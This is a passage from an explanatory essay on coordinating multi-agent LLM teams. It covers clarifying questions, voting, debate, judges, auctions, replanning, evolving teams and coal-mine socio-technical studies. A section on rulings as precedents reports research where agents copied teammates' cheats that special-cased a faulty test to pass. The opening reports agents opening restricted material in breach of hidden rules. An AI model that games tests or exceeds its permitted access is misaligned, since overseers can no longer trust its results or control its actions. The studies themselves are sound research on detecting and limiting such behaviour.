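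Agents finished 77.5% of the tasks with missing constraints but broke a hidden rule every time, usually by opening restricted material. In at least one of these tasks, the instructions omitted the rule and encouraged agents to use any material that seemed useful, so an agent could hardly have known there was something to ask.

The harness, which is the software around an agent, affected how often agents asked for clarification more than the model did. Agents asked in 26.6% of incomplete tasks in a harness called NullClaw, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three harnesses. A team's designer may therefore be able to change how often agents ask by changing the harness.

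Training can also help. Trinh and colleagues trained a model with 32 billion parameters, rewarding it with 0.3 points for each question that identified a gap and deducting 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. They added a final reward based on the share of gaps it had found. The model got better at asking questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks and vice versa, although each test had only 30 tasks.

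### Questions between agents

These experiments all study a single agent and a user. In a team, information also goes missing between agents, as it did between the revenue planner and the executor. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a small controller called AgentAsk to catch such errors. They first examined 824 logs of agent teams message by message and sorted the errors into four types.

| Error type | What goes wrong | Share of errors | Fixed by one question |
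|---|---|---|---|
| Signal corruption | A wrong result passes to the next agent as fact | 36.8% | 75.4% |
| Data gap | The message leaves out a detail the next agent needs | 29.1% | 82.5% |
| Referential drift | Two agents use the same name for different things, or different names for one | 27.3% | 58.3% |
| Capability gap | The work goes to an agent that isn't suited to it | 6.8% | 49.5% |

The last column comes from later tests of AgentAsk. Data gaps are the easiest to fix, probably because the sender usually still has the missing detail.

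AgentAsk inspects each message before the next agent acts on it, and decides whether to ask a question, which agent to ask and what to say. It runs on a model with only 4 billion parameters. Lin and colleagues first trained it to copy the decisions of a stronger model, then used reinforcement learning. It gained a point if one question resolved the problem and lost a point if another was needed. It also lost points for asking repeatedly, and received a further reward based on whether the team's final answer was correct.

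AgentAsk raised average accuracy by 3.3 to 3.5 percentage points when added to four existing team frameworks with nothing else changed. The tests covered maths, general knowledge and short programming problems. The abstract's figure of up to 4.69 points is the average gain in one framework when the much larger GPT-5 asked the questions. On one set of maths problems, AgentAsk made the team 8% slower and added about 5% to its cost, while GPT-5 made it 29% slower and added 34%. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 94.9% with AgentAsk and 95.1% with GPT-5, up from 93.3% without questions.

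These gains are worth the extra model calls, but the teams ran on GPT-4o-mini, an old and weak model, and newer agents may make fewer such errors. The baseline teams also made fewer model calls, so part of the gain might come from checking the messages a second time, whatever the method.

For an unclear request, the bigger limitation is that AgentAsk directs its questions to other agents. The test problems were complete, so some agent could usually work out the answer. In the revenue team, AgentAsk might ask the planner why the first quarter starts in January, and the planner would probably reply that it meant calendar quarters. That would reveal the assumption, but the controller would still have to ask the user whether it was right.

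## Arbitrating: settling disagreements between agents

Suppose the executor finds the "fiscal_quarter" column and objects to the plan, but the planner still treats January as the start of the first quarter. How the controller should settle this disagreement depends on its cause.

### Four causes of disagreement

| What the agents disagree about | Example in the revenue team | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
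| A fact | The executor and the reviewer get different totals for January | Run a test, such as repeating the query |
| The meaning of the task | The planner assumes calendar quarters and the executor assumes fiscal ones | Ask the user |
| Which goal comes first | The executor wants to deliver by noon and the reviewer wants another check | Apply a priority rule that a person set in advance |
| A shared resource | Two agents want to edit the same file | Use an allocation procedure, such as a lock or an auction |

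The cause of a disagreement isn't always obvious. If the planner and the reviewer report different revenue for "Q1", the disagreement could be about the revenue itself or about what "Q1" means. The controller can ask each agent which months it added up, then rerun both queries. If the months differ and both totals are correct, the agents disagree about what "Q1" means, and more tests on the data won't help.

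### Why a vote can't settle what "quarterly" means

A vote is the easiest procedure to run. Its appeal comes from Condorcet's jury theorem. If three voters are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 78% of the time, and with nine such voters this rises to 90%.

The agents' guesses about the user are not independent in this way. Suppose each agent thinks the user is 70% likely to mean calendar quarters, because that is the word's usual meaning. All three vote for calendar quarters, and the team is wrong the 30% of the time that the user wants fiscal ones. A team of ninety-nine agents would be wrong just as often, because they would all vote the same way.

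Discussion before the vote wouldn't help either, because the agents would still be missing information from the user. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) explains that agents that share one model and one set of documents can point out details to each other, but can't add a missing source by talking.

### How much a second vote is worth

Even on factual questions, agents often make the same mistakes. A standard formula from survey statistics converts n correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

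effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between the voters' errors, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. As n grows, the result approaches 1/ρ, so when ρ is 0.1, a thousand voters are equivalent to only about ten independent ones.

In practice, the correlation can be much higher. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.96 among three model calls that each produced a trading signal, which makes the three calls equivalent to 1.03 independent votes. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026), thirty debating copies of a small model produced about as much variety as 1.2 independent agents on hard multiple-choice questions. Mixing three model families raised the limit to about 1.9 independent agents.

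Using models from different companies helps less than one might hope. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine votes equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. The majority was right on 72% of items, whereas independent voters with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

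The best single model scored 71.8%, nearly the same as the panel, and on two other datasets it beat the panel. That comparison is a little unfair to voting, because the best model usually isn't known in advance. The answers counted as correct were the majority view of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of the models' answers marked wrong were minority readings.

A simple majority may also be the wrong threshold. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) analysed 174,384 yes-or-no votes by 28 models. Loss was 13% lower than with majority voting when the number of approvals required depended on how serious each kind of mistake was, even with a method that ignored correlations between the models' errors. For an email to the board, the controller might reasonably require every agent to approve.

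### Debate

Agents can also debate, revising their answers before they vote. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) tested how much the debate itself contributes. Five copies of a small model answered questions from seven benchmarks, covering subjects such as arithmetic, medicine and common sense. The study compared a vote on the first answers with a vote after two, three or five rounds of debate.

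| Average accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Best form of debate | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Worst form of debate | 65.5% | 56.7% |

Voting scored higher than debate on average with both models, and it needed far fewer model calls. But with Qwen, its lead came entirely from arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and the best debate 76%. Across the other six benchmarks, the two were about equal overall.

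Choi and colleagues explain the result with a model in which each agent keeps a tally for every possible answer and adds the answers it reads. Suppose all the agents give the correct answer with a 60% chance. On average, 60% of the answers an agent reads are correct, so its belief in the correct answer rises in some debates and falls in others but stays at 60% on average. By contrast, a majority vote among five independent agents has a 68% chance of being correct.

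This model assumes that agents count answers and ignore the arguments for them, which seems to underestimate good debaters. When Choi and colleagues let agents keep any correct answer, debate easily beat voting. A real team could do something similar on questions where it can reliably test answers.

Later work mostly examines when debate helps. *When Debate Helps* (2026) found almost no gain over voting with Qwen2.5-3B but a lasting gain with the newer Qwen3-4B. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) reports that discussion helped forecasters little when they all had the same evidence, and concludes that designers should deliberately give agents different evidence.

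Some of the apparent benefit of debate may also come from agents reviewing their own answers. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that debate raised a small model's accuracy on hard maths problems by 16 percentage points, from a baseline of 10%. Agents that reread only their own earlier answers gained 18 points.

The planner and the executor on the revenue team have different evidence, so a short exchange between them could reveal that "quarterly" is ambiguous, but it couldn't reveal which quarters the user wants.

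### A judging agent

A controller could instead let another agent decide between the two arguments. The worst form of debate in the table worked much like this, with a central agent combining the others' answers in each round. With Qwen, it scored as low as 43% on arithmetic, while a vote on the same model's first answers scored 99%. Those were small models, and a stronger judge would surely do better at arithmetic.

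Judgments of quality can depend heavily on which model makes them. In *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026) had five frontier models score the clarity of the same reports. The models' agreement was between 0.08 and 0.17, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed more often about which of two reports was better, since part of the disagreement in scores came from one model being stricter than the rest.

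A judge is more useful if it can check the reasoning behind each answer. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) recommends examining whether that reasoning is valid, because several agents may share the same bad assumption. In the revenue team, an auditor could trace both totals back to the line where the planner chose January.

### An agent with authority

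Many teams have a manager that can overrule the other agents. Agachan and colleagues tested whether this improves the work by comparing two teams. Each team wrote one business report on each of the same 43 gaming laptops, using specifications and customer reviews. Both teams had a researcher, an analyst, a writer, a critic and a manager, with the same worker prompts, tools and data. For each laptop, the same models filled the same roles in both teams.

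In the hierarchical team, the manager had "loop-back authority", which let it reject an agent's work and order a revision up to twice per run. In the flat team, the manager could only comment and pass the work on.

Five model judges rated each report from 1 to 5 on utility (how deep and practical the analysis was) and writing clarity (structure, coherence and conciseness). A script checked the technical specifications separately.

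The flat team scored slightly higher than the hierarchical team on utility (4.72 compared with 4.62) and clarity (by about 0.09 points). The utility result held whichever judge the researchers left out, but the clarity result did not always reach statistical significance. Both teams got nearly all the specifications right. The hierarchical team used 51.5% more tokens.

The difference arose during revision. The hierarchical writer's first drafts were about the same as the flat team's reports in length, vocabulary and use of hedging words such as "may" and "could". When ordered to revise, the writer mostly softened its claims without rethinking them. It typically kept 88% of the text and added more hedging, and the final hierarchical reports contained 53% more hedging words than the flat ones.

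The differences in quality are small, and people may not notice them. Two human raters compared 20 pairs of reports, chose the flat report in 21 of 39 decisions, and often disagreed. The extra hedging could sometimes be justified caution. The managers also differed in slightly more than authority, because the hierarchical manager read all the team's work while the flat manager read only the latest output.

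Agachan and colleagues recommend triggering a revision when a check fails, for example because a section is missing or a claim is unsupported, rather than on a manager's opinion. They didn't test this rule, but it fits the Argonne experiment, where a reviewer's unsupported doubts kept answers from reaching the evaluator.

### An auction

When agents compete for the same task or resource, an auction can work well. *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh, 2026) tested one in a simulation where four defenders protect an area from two or four intruders for 40 seconds. A language model, usually Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, made decisions for each side.

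They compared three kinds of team:

- In the commander team, one defender's model assigned every defender a task.
- In the independent team, each defender scored the possible tasks with a formula that its model could adjust, then took the task with its own highest score.
- In the consensus team, defenders used the same scores as bids. They exchanged bids with their neighbours, and a defender that was outbid had to choose another task, until no two claimed the same one.

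Each team played 300 episodes across a perfect network and four kinds of disruption. Excluding episodes with falsified reports, intruders got past the consensus team in 15% of episodes, the independent team in 29% and the commander team in 32%.

The comparison between the consensus and independent teams is the most informative, because they differed only in the auction. On a perfect network, two or more independent defenders were doing the same task in 68% of checks, but this never happened in the consensus team. Duplicated work also left some intruders unchased. Across the network conditions without falsified reports, a known intruder had no defender chasing it 42% of the time in the independent team, compared with 13% in the consensus team.

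The commander team rarely duplicated work either. It did badly partly because the commander almost never sent anyone to scout, so intruders stayed unseen for longer. It also relied on messages getting through. When the defenders' radio range was short, only 61% of the orders that would have changed a task arrived. The commander team's rate of successful intrusions rose by 18 percentage points, while the consensus team's rate hardly changed.

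These results don't show that central control is always worse. With the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol as commander, intruders got through in 8 of 60 episodes on a perfect network, compared with 15 of 60 with the cheaper model. The simulation also paused while the models generated their responses, whereas a real intruder would keep moving.

Auctions can fail when agents can't exchange bids to settle their claims. When defenders had short radio range, duplicated work returned in 27% of checks. Auctions can also fail if the bids aren't sensible. Intrusions against the consensus team rose from 15% to 53% when Ullah and colleagues gave the cheap model much more control over the scoring formula.

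For the revenue team, an auction could decide which of two free agents draws the charts, but it would be a poor way to choose between fiscal and calendar quarters. If agents bid their confidence, the planner would bid highest because it never considered the alternative.

### Referral to a person

The controller can also pass the disagreement to a person. This is the right choice for the disagreement over "quarterly" if that person is the user or knows what the user wants, since anyone else would also be guessing.

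The size of the majority can help the controller decide when to refer a factual dispute. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the example of 14 independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time. Their majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% when they split eight to six. A person who sees only the majority's answer can't tell how close the vote was.

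A test can sometimes settle a close vote without a person. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) describes a system that runs an exact logic checker when five models split three to two. Testing first saves people's attention for questions that no test can answer. But models often share errors, so a controller that checks only close votes will miss mistakes on which all the agents agree.

### How a ruling becomes a precedent

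Other agents may treat a ruling as guidance for their own work. Vaid (2026) studied this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, using programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Agents had instructions not to write code specially for the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it broke these instructions to pass.

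When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, with each piece labelled "accepted" or "rejected" by an automatic check. Among agents that saw a cheat labelled "accepted", 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Vaid then changed only the cheat's label. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%, and most agents also copied a cheat labelled "rejected". In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheats also cheated. Rejection helped, but much less than a designer would want. One likely reason is that even a rejected entry contains code that passes the test.

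The timing of an objection also mattered. When an honest agent warned the team about an unlabelled cheat, 20% of agents cheated, compared with 82% when the same warning came after the record had listed the cheat as accepted. A controller should therefore collect objections before it rules.

The effect depends on the model. Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw that a cheat had been accepted. The experiments also gave agents an unusually strong reason to copy the cheat, since code that didn't cheat could never pass. Agents might be less likely to copy an ordinary ruling about quarters.

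A ruling made in a hurry could mislead agents in later tasks. Suppose the board meets in an hour, and the controller accepts a table that uses calendar quarters because there is no time to ask which quarters the company uses. If the controller logs only "Table accepted, Q1 = January to March", next month the planner may take this as the company's convention.

A general disclaimer may not prevent this copying. When Vaid added a note that the record was for information only, GPT-4.1's copying rate fell only from 86% to 80%. A note that the test was known to be faulty reduced it to 44%. The log entry should therefore name the specific problem, for example "Accepted for today's meeting only. The user has not confirmed the type of quarter."

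### Should the controller leave disagreements visible?

A controller that settles every dispute quickly may hide a useful warning. LaPosta, in *Conflict as Telemetry for Illegible AI* (2026), proposes that companies treat repeated escalations, reversals and rework as early signs that it is unclear who owns a decision. If the planner and the executor disagree about quarters every month, the company probably needs a written convention more than another ruling. LaPosta reports no results, but says the method has failed if the time people need to explain a decision doesn't fall by 30% after two rounds.

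Disagreement can also fade without anyone resolving it. In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents discussed and scored cases over five rounds, and the variance between their scores usually fell by about half or more. A controller that measures disagreement should therefore record the agents' views before they talk.

The minority is sometimes right as well. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while at least one model was right on 98.4%. The vote therefore discarded a correct answer on about 14% of the questions, though some of those answers may have been lucky guesses, since there were 15 models and only a few possible answers.

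Unresolved disagreements between agents can keep a team from working. The independent defenders, for example, left known intruders alone while several of them chased the same one. Two agents that both insist on editing the same file could cause similar problems in an office.

A controller can often let work continue while keeping the disagreement on record. It could tell the executor to build the table by calendar quarter and add a note that the user may have wanted fiscal quarters. This is reasonable for a draft, which the team can redo, but not for an email to the board. Disputes over who draws the charts don't need such a note, because once one agent has the task there is usually nothing left to find out. LaPosta expects conflict to be a poor warning sign when a shortage of resources causes it.

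## Replanning: changing the plan and the team

If the executor builds a draft using calendar quarters and adds a note saying so, the user may reply that they wanted fiscal quarters. The reply ends the disagreement, but the plan is still wrong, and the controller has to decide how much to change.

### Three depths of change

The controller can repair one step, replace the rest of the plan, or change the team.

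| Change | When it fits | What the team keeps | What it discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair a step | One step fails, but the rest of the plan still makes sense | The plan, the roles and all other results | The failed step and anything built on its output |
| Replace the plan | An assumption behind many steps is false, or repairs keep failing | The goal, the roles and any results that are still valid | The remaining steps and the work that relied on the assumption |
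| Change roles or membership | Any new plan would fail for the same reason, because no agent has the information, tools or authority it needs | The goal and the written records | Some role instructions, and often whatever the old agents had in their context windows |

In the revenue team, a misspelled column name needs only a repair. The user's reply about fiscal quarters calls for a new plan, but some of the old work is still usable. If the executor saved its totals by month, it only has to group them differently. *Dittany* (2026) recommends that agent teams find the results that are still valid and plan only the missing work. If the executor builds the wrong table again next month because it never sees the user's request, the controller should change the executor's role so that it sees the request.

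*A Closed-Loop Multi-Agent Framework for Robust Multi-Robot Manipulation* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot team that makes this kind of choice. If a robot's grip slips, the checking agent plans another attempt without changing the overall plan. If an object is out of a fixed arm's reach, another attempt would fail too, so the planning agent sends a mobile robot instead. When the researchers disturbed a shelving task, the system detected 90% of the failures and always found a suitable new plan. But it completed only 40% of the disturbed runs, compared with 60% of undisturbed ones, because the robots still had to carry out the new plan.

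### Repairing the plan or starting again

*Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared repairing a travel plan with replanning it from scratch. In each of 500 cases, a flight, hotel or attraction became unavailable after the traveller had accepted an itinerary. One method used a language model and a constraint solver to plan the whole trip again. Another repaired the part of the plan around the problem, and widened the repair if that failed.

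The best version of full replanning succeeded in 97.0% of cases and repair in 96.8%, a difference of one case. But a successful new plan changed 6.6 items on average and kept 65% of the itinerary, while a successful repair changed one and kept 93%. When several things went wrong at once, full replanning with the strongest model did best.

In a quarter of the 500 cases, no itinerary could meet the request, and the correct response was to report this. Full replanning did so in all of these cases with Gemini 3.8 Flash but in only 68% of them with DeepSeek V4 Flash. A controller therefore also needs the option to give up and tell the user why.

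The comparison is a little unfair to full replanning, which wasn't told to stay close to the old itinerary. The traveller's request also never changed, whereas the revenue team has to replan because it misread the request. The repair method worked on a structured plan, without a language model. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) points out that language models write their plans in ordinary prose, so someone would have to translate them into a structured form before a method like this could repair them.

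To repair a plan, the controller also has to find the fault. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) tested this on 51 faulty plans by GPT-3.5, with GPT-5.4 simulating a user who helped correct them. When the simulated user had to pick out the faulty part and comment on it, almost none of the plans were repaired. Comments on the whole plan worked better, probably because the faults were often spread across it. Plans by such an old model are a poor guide to current ones, but the revenue team's mistake is also hard to locate, because it appears in the table but starts in the planner's first line. *Repair the Core, Not the Symptom* (2026) recommends correcting the connected group of steps that spreads an error, though the step where the error shows up may not be in that group.

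How far a fault spreads depends on how the steps depend on each other. Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, derives the average number of steps that a team must recheck after a fault in one randomly chosen step:

steps to recheck = 1 + R / n

Here n is the number of steps, and R is the number of pairs in which one step depends on the other, directly or indirectly. In a six-step plan where each step needs the one before, R is 15 and the team rechecks 3.5 steps on average. If the plan instead has two independent branches of three steps, R is 6 and the average falls to 2. The planner's guess about quarters is in the first step, so every step that depends on it needs checking, though some may turn out to be fine, as the monthly totals were.

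Tewari assumes that the cost of repair rises as the damage spreads, while the cost of a new plan stays the same. The best policy is then to repair up to some level of damage and replan beyond it, provided a new plan is worth its cost.

### How often to reconsider

A plan can also go out of date without any step failing, so the controller must decide how often to reconsider it. *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) studied this question in Tileworld, a simulated grid where an agent earns points by reaching holes before they disappear. The grid kept changing while an agent was thinking. Bold agents finished their current plan before reconsidering, while cautious agents reconsidered at every opportunity.

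Bold agents did better when holes came and went slowly, because cautious ones wasted time checking plans that were still good. But cautious agents could do better when the world changed quickly, because bold ones kept heading for holes that had already vanished. Agents also gained more by sticking to their current plan when making a new one took longer.

In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated the experiment in a more complicated Tileworld, with 14 levels of commitment and 11 speeds of change. The most committed agent scored higher on average than the least committed one at every speed. Its advantage was small in slow worlds, where agents had plenty of time to think. The advantage grew as the pace increased, then shrank in the fastest worlds, where ignoring a new opportunity did more harm. At the slowest and fastest speeds, the difference was too small to detect reliably.

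Unlike a completely bold agent, Pollack's agent could interrupt its plan for something obviously important, which may be why commitment never hurt its performance. A controller could likewise ignore small changes but always react to important events, such as a message from the user.

In some newer experiments, frequent replanning works much better. *PilotRL* (2025) reports that a language-model agent's success rate was about 15% lower when it updated its plan every five steps instead of every step, but the agent was trained to update at every step, which favours that schedule. In *Replanning in Planar Pushing with Learned Dynamics* (2026), a controller that pushed objects succeeded on an average of 33.7 of 64 tasks when it replanned at every step, and 12.9 when it replanned every six steps. It relied on a learned model of how objects move, so its plans probably became inaccurate quickly.

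Replanning can also help when an agent wrote its first plan without knowing much. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) found that web agents completed more of their tasks after one round of replanning, apparently because they had explored the site by then. The revenue planner could benefit in the same way once the executor has opened the database.

In these experiments, though, no other agents were relying on the plan. In a team, a change that helps the planner slightly can require the other agents to redo a lot of their work.

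### Thrashing and its remedies

Thrashing means changing plans so often that the team makes little progress on any of them. For example, the revenue team could get its refund figures from either the accounts database or the monthly reports. After each query, the other source looks slightly quicker, so the team switches again and leaves its work half-finished.

A minimum time between changes lets a new plan produce some results before the controller judges it. The rule needs exceptions for urgent errors, such as when a team is about to send the wrong table to the board.

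A threshold for change stops the team from switching for a small gain. If switching would throw away 5 actions of work and the other source looks 3 actions quicker, the team should stay with its current source. The team may therefore be right to continue with a plan it wouldn't choose if it were starting now. Engineers and economists call this hysteresis.

A controller with a limit on attempts stops replanning and asks a person when it reaches that limit. Magentic-One's stall counter instead triggers replanning.

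Tewari extends the idea of a threshold to include the cost of a new plan to other agents. If σ is the cost to them of each changed step, the controller should keep a repaired plan when

σ × (steps a new plan changes − steps a repair changes) ≥ quality gap + cost of repair − cost of a new plan

The quality gap is how much worse the repaired plan is than a new one. Suppose the repaired plan takes 6 more actions to carry out, making the repair takes 2 actions, and writing a new plan takes 3. Before counting the effect on other agents, the new plan saves 6 + 2 − 3 = 5 actions. But suppose it also changes 8 steps, while the repair changes only 3. The repair is then better if each changed step adds more than 5 / (8 − 3) = 1 action to the other agents' work.

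As planning takes less effort, the disruption that a new plan causes teammates becomes the main reason to keep the old one. An agent that can replan with almost no effort, and that ignores the effect on its teammates, will replan at nearly every disturbance.

Tewari also describes "patch debt", the growing difficulty of working with a plan that has been repaired many times, and suggests counting the repairs and rebuilding the plan once they reach a limit. Tewari checked the formulas numerically but ran no agents, so this is all still theory, and a designer would have to measure the costs.

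### Evolving Agent Teams

Cao and colleagues built a system that changes roles, coordination and records during a long task. Its main tasks were to write faster programs for graphics chips, including one that performs a calculation the language model DeepSeek-V3 uses to generate text. The score was the program's speed relative to an expert-written version.

A supervising agent reviews the team at the end of each run and at fixed intervals to find out why progress has slowed. For example, the agents may have drifted towards an easier approach, lost an earlier finding, got stuck on a bug, or spent their effort on tiny improvements.

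The supervisor then designs the next team, writing the roles itself instead of choosing them from a list. It has created a "Profiling Scientist" to measure where a program loses time, and a "Challenger" to test claims that a program can't get faster. It also decides whether agents work in sequence or in parallel, where they record their findings, and what the next team must read. The code, the reports and the supervisor's reasons for each change stay in a shared file system, so the next team can use what the last one learned.

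Before the sixth version, three teams in a row had tried to move part of the calculation onto the chip's fast matrix hardware, and all had failed for the same reason. The supervisor concluded that one session was too short both to debug this part and to fit it into the program. It had already given an agent the option of starting a helper, but the agent never did, so the supervisor created the separate debugger itself. The debugger also failed, but a second agent, working on the rest of the program, made 12 changes that raised the program's speed from 0.34 to 0.49 times that of the expert version.

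Before the eighth version, the supervisor noticed that three teams in a row had ignored a useful recommendation. The fourth team had suggested a different way of using the matrix hardware, but only in its own report. The supervisor added a "Knowledge Integrator" to combine all the findings into one plan, and required later teams to read that plan. The speed rose only from 0.50 to 0.51, but the suggested method passed its first test, and the ninth team built it into the program. The old measurements no longer applied to the new design, so the next team first took new ones, then raised the speed by a further 32%.

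(The expert version's time excludes some preparation work in these intermediate scores, which makes them stricter than the overall results below.)

### The bug that no agent looked for

For comparison, Cao and colleagues gave the same task to a fixed team with a planner, a hardware researcher, an implementer and a profiler. The team took much longer than a single agent to produce its first correct program, mostly because of one kind of bug.

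The chip's matrix hardware needs data stored in memory as tiles of 8 by 64 values. The implementer had stored the data row by row, which corrupted the results without causing an error message. The researcher knew the required layout and the implementer had the code, so together they had what they needed to find the bug.

They discussed it in messages and agreed on several of the numbers, which led them to look for the problem elsewhere. All four agents had permission to read the code, but nobody else opened the implementer's file to check the layout. The researcher's role was to supply expertise, not to inspect other agents' work, and the prompts told agents to answer questions rather than look for problems. A single agent with the specification and the code in its context window would probably have spotted the mismatch.

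Repairing steps didn't help because the team kept repairing the wrong ones. Cao and colleagues propose changing roles so that one agent's job includes reading the others' work, but they did not test this change on the fixed team.

### How much the redesigns helped

| System | Speed relative to the expert version | Model | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.51 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Best of two |
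| Fixed four-role team | 0.55 or 0.31 | Claude Opus 4.7 | One |
| Evolving team | 0.74 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Best of two |

The single agent and the evolving team had the same token budget. With a larger budget, the evolving team's program ran on average 1.21 times as fast as the expert version after more than 100 changes to the team.

Cao and colleagues give two different scores for the fixed team, 0.55 in the introduction and 0.31 in the experiment section. At 0.55 the fixed team slightly beats the single agent, but at 0.31 its roles seem to have done real harm. The evolving team scores highest with either figure, using the older model.

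The gap between the single agent and the evolving team is probably not just luck. The single agent levelled off between 0.44 and 0.51, while two runs of the evolving team reached 0.72 and 0.69 in a separate test with an $800 budget. The comparison between the evolving team and the fixed team is much weaker because it rests on a single run. It also can't separate the benefit of new roles from that of better records, since the evolving team had both.

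Later tests with Claude Opus 5.5 gave mixed results. On a program for an AMD chip, the team reached 2.13 times the starting speed for $300, while a single agent reached 1.65 times. On a system that runs a large language model on a laptop, which an earlier team had already made about three times as fast, both gained about 5% for $200. But the team used its time better, and had gained 8% by the 20-hour deadline after spending $509.

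The goal was clear throughout. Every program got a score, so the supervisor could tell when progress had stopped and whether a new team had done better. The experiments therefore test how well a team adapts when the work changes, for example from fixing errors to improving speed, but not whether it can discover that it has misunderstood the request. The revenue team could make its wrong table faster and neater without getting a signal that the table was wrong.

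### Changing roles without breaking the team

A redesign can also remove something the team needs. *MetaGen* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) limits this risk by making small changes. For each task, a language model proposes new roles, and the system adds the most promising to a small permanent core. For programming, the core is an agent that passes on the request, a programmer and an evaluator. If the result fails a check, the system rewrites the prompt of an unhelpful role and may remove or swap one link between agents, but it can't remove the last path to the agent that gives the final answer. It then tries again, up to a fixed number of rounds.

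With DeepSeek-V3, MetaGen solved 95.1% of the 164 short programming exercises in HumanEval, compared with 92.7% when it couldn't make changes during a task. The difference is about four exercises. On a mixed series of 150 questions, it got 139 right, while a team with fixed roles and links got 135 and a team with random changes to its links got 136. The gains are small, and some of them might come from having another attempt rather than from the changes themselves.

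Ge and Guo (2026), in *Roles with Rails*, instead set conditions that any role change must meet. Their system can add or remove a role only if the team keeps five agreements:

- Some agent still covers each skill that the tasks require.
- Agents can still pass work to each other in a form that the receiver can use.
- Some agent can still check the work.
- One protected agent still gives the final answer.
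- The answer still has the required format.

Removing the revenue team's reviewer, for instance, would break the agreement about checking. The system tries each permitted change on a task and keeps it only if the score improves enough. Otherwise, it restores the old team exactly.

Changing the roles added little by itself. When Ge and Guo switched off only this part of the system, scores fell by 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points. Switching off the protection of essential roles lowered scores by a similar amount, 1.0 to 1.6 points. Changing roles at random did much more damage, lowering the score on maths and physics problems from the full system's 65.4% to 50.9%. With the small model Qwen3-8B, a fixed team designed by hand scored slightly higher on average than the full system.

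MetaGen can make changes in response to a failure during the current task, while Ge and Guo's system edits its roles during training, on problems with known answers. For a new task, Ge and Guo's system can choose which of those roles to use, but it can't create a new role when the task goes wrong.

Requiring immediate improvement can also block changes that would help later. In the first redesign that Cao and colleagues describe, the supervisor added a "Disciplinarian" to stop an agent from avoiding the matrix hardware. Speed fell from 0.15 to 0.065 times that of the expert version, but the team now had its first correct program using that hardware, and later versions depended on it. A rule requiring immediate improvement would have rejected the change.

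The five agreements are easier to apply to an unclear task, because a controller can check most of them without knowing the right answer. But none requires any agent to see the user's original request or be able to ask about it. The revenue team already keeps all five, so a designer would need to add that requirement.

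## What socio-technical systems theory says about fixed roles

A team can have all the skills and checks it needs but no member who looks after the whole task. Researchers found this problem in British coal mines around 1950. Their work led to socio-technical systems theory, which is largely an argument against dividing work into narrow, fixed roles.

### The longwall mines

Eric Trist, a social scientist at the Tavistock Institute in London, and Ken Bamforth, a former miner training there, published "Some Social and Psychological Consequences of the Longwall Method of Coal-Getting" in 1951. The paper examined how mechanisation had changed miners' work. Trist (1981), in *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, recalled that small groups had once handled the whole job of getting coal and managed themselves. Longwall mining put many more men on one long coal face and gave each of them a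 single task. Supervisors took over coordination and became coercive.

The tasks formed a three-shift cycle. Men on the first shift cut under the coal by machine and broke it up with explosives. On the second, fillers shovelled it onto a conveyor and propped up the roof. On the third, pullers moved the conveyor forward for the next cut. Each shift took over whatever work the previous one had left undone.

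Trist and Bamforth also knew of a new seam in South Yorkshire where groups of miners swapped jobs and shifts among themselves with very little supervision. Their output was high and their absence was low. The regional coal board objected to any mention of the seam, so the 1951 paper covered only the conventional method.

### Fourteen groups or one

In *Alternative Work Organizations*, Trist, Higgin and colleagues describe a later Tavistock study that compared the two ways of working on two longwall faces in the same seam, at neighbouring pits with the same cutting technology. On the conventional face, each of 14 groups did one task and had its own pay arrangement. On the composite face, the men formed a single group, shared their pay equally, and rotated jobs and shifts by rules they had made themselves.

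| | Conventional face | Composite face |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 38 | 41 |
| Main tasks per man | 1.0 | 3.6 |
| Time spent on work outside the cycle | 32% | Under 1% |
| Cycles running late after the filling shift | 69% | 5% |
| Output per man per shift | 3.5 tons | 5.3 tons |
| Output as a share of estimated potential | 78% | 95% |
| Absence | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| Weeks before losing a cut | 12 | 65 |

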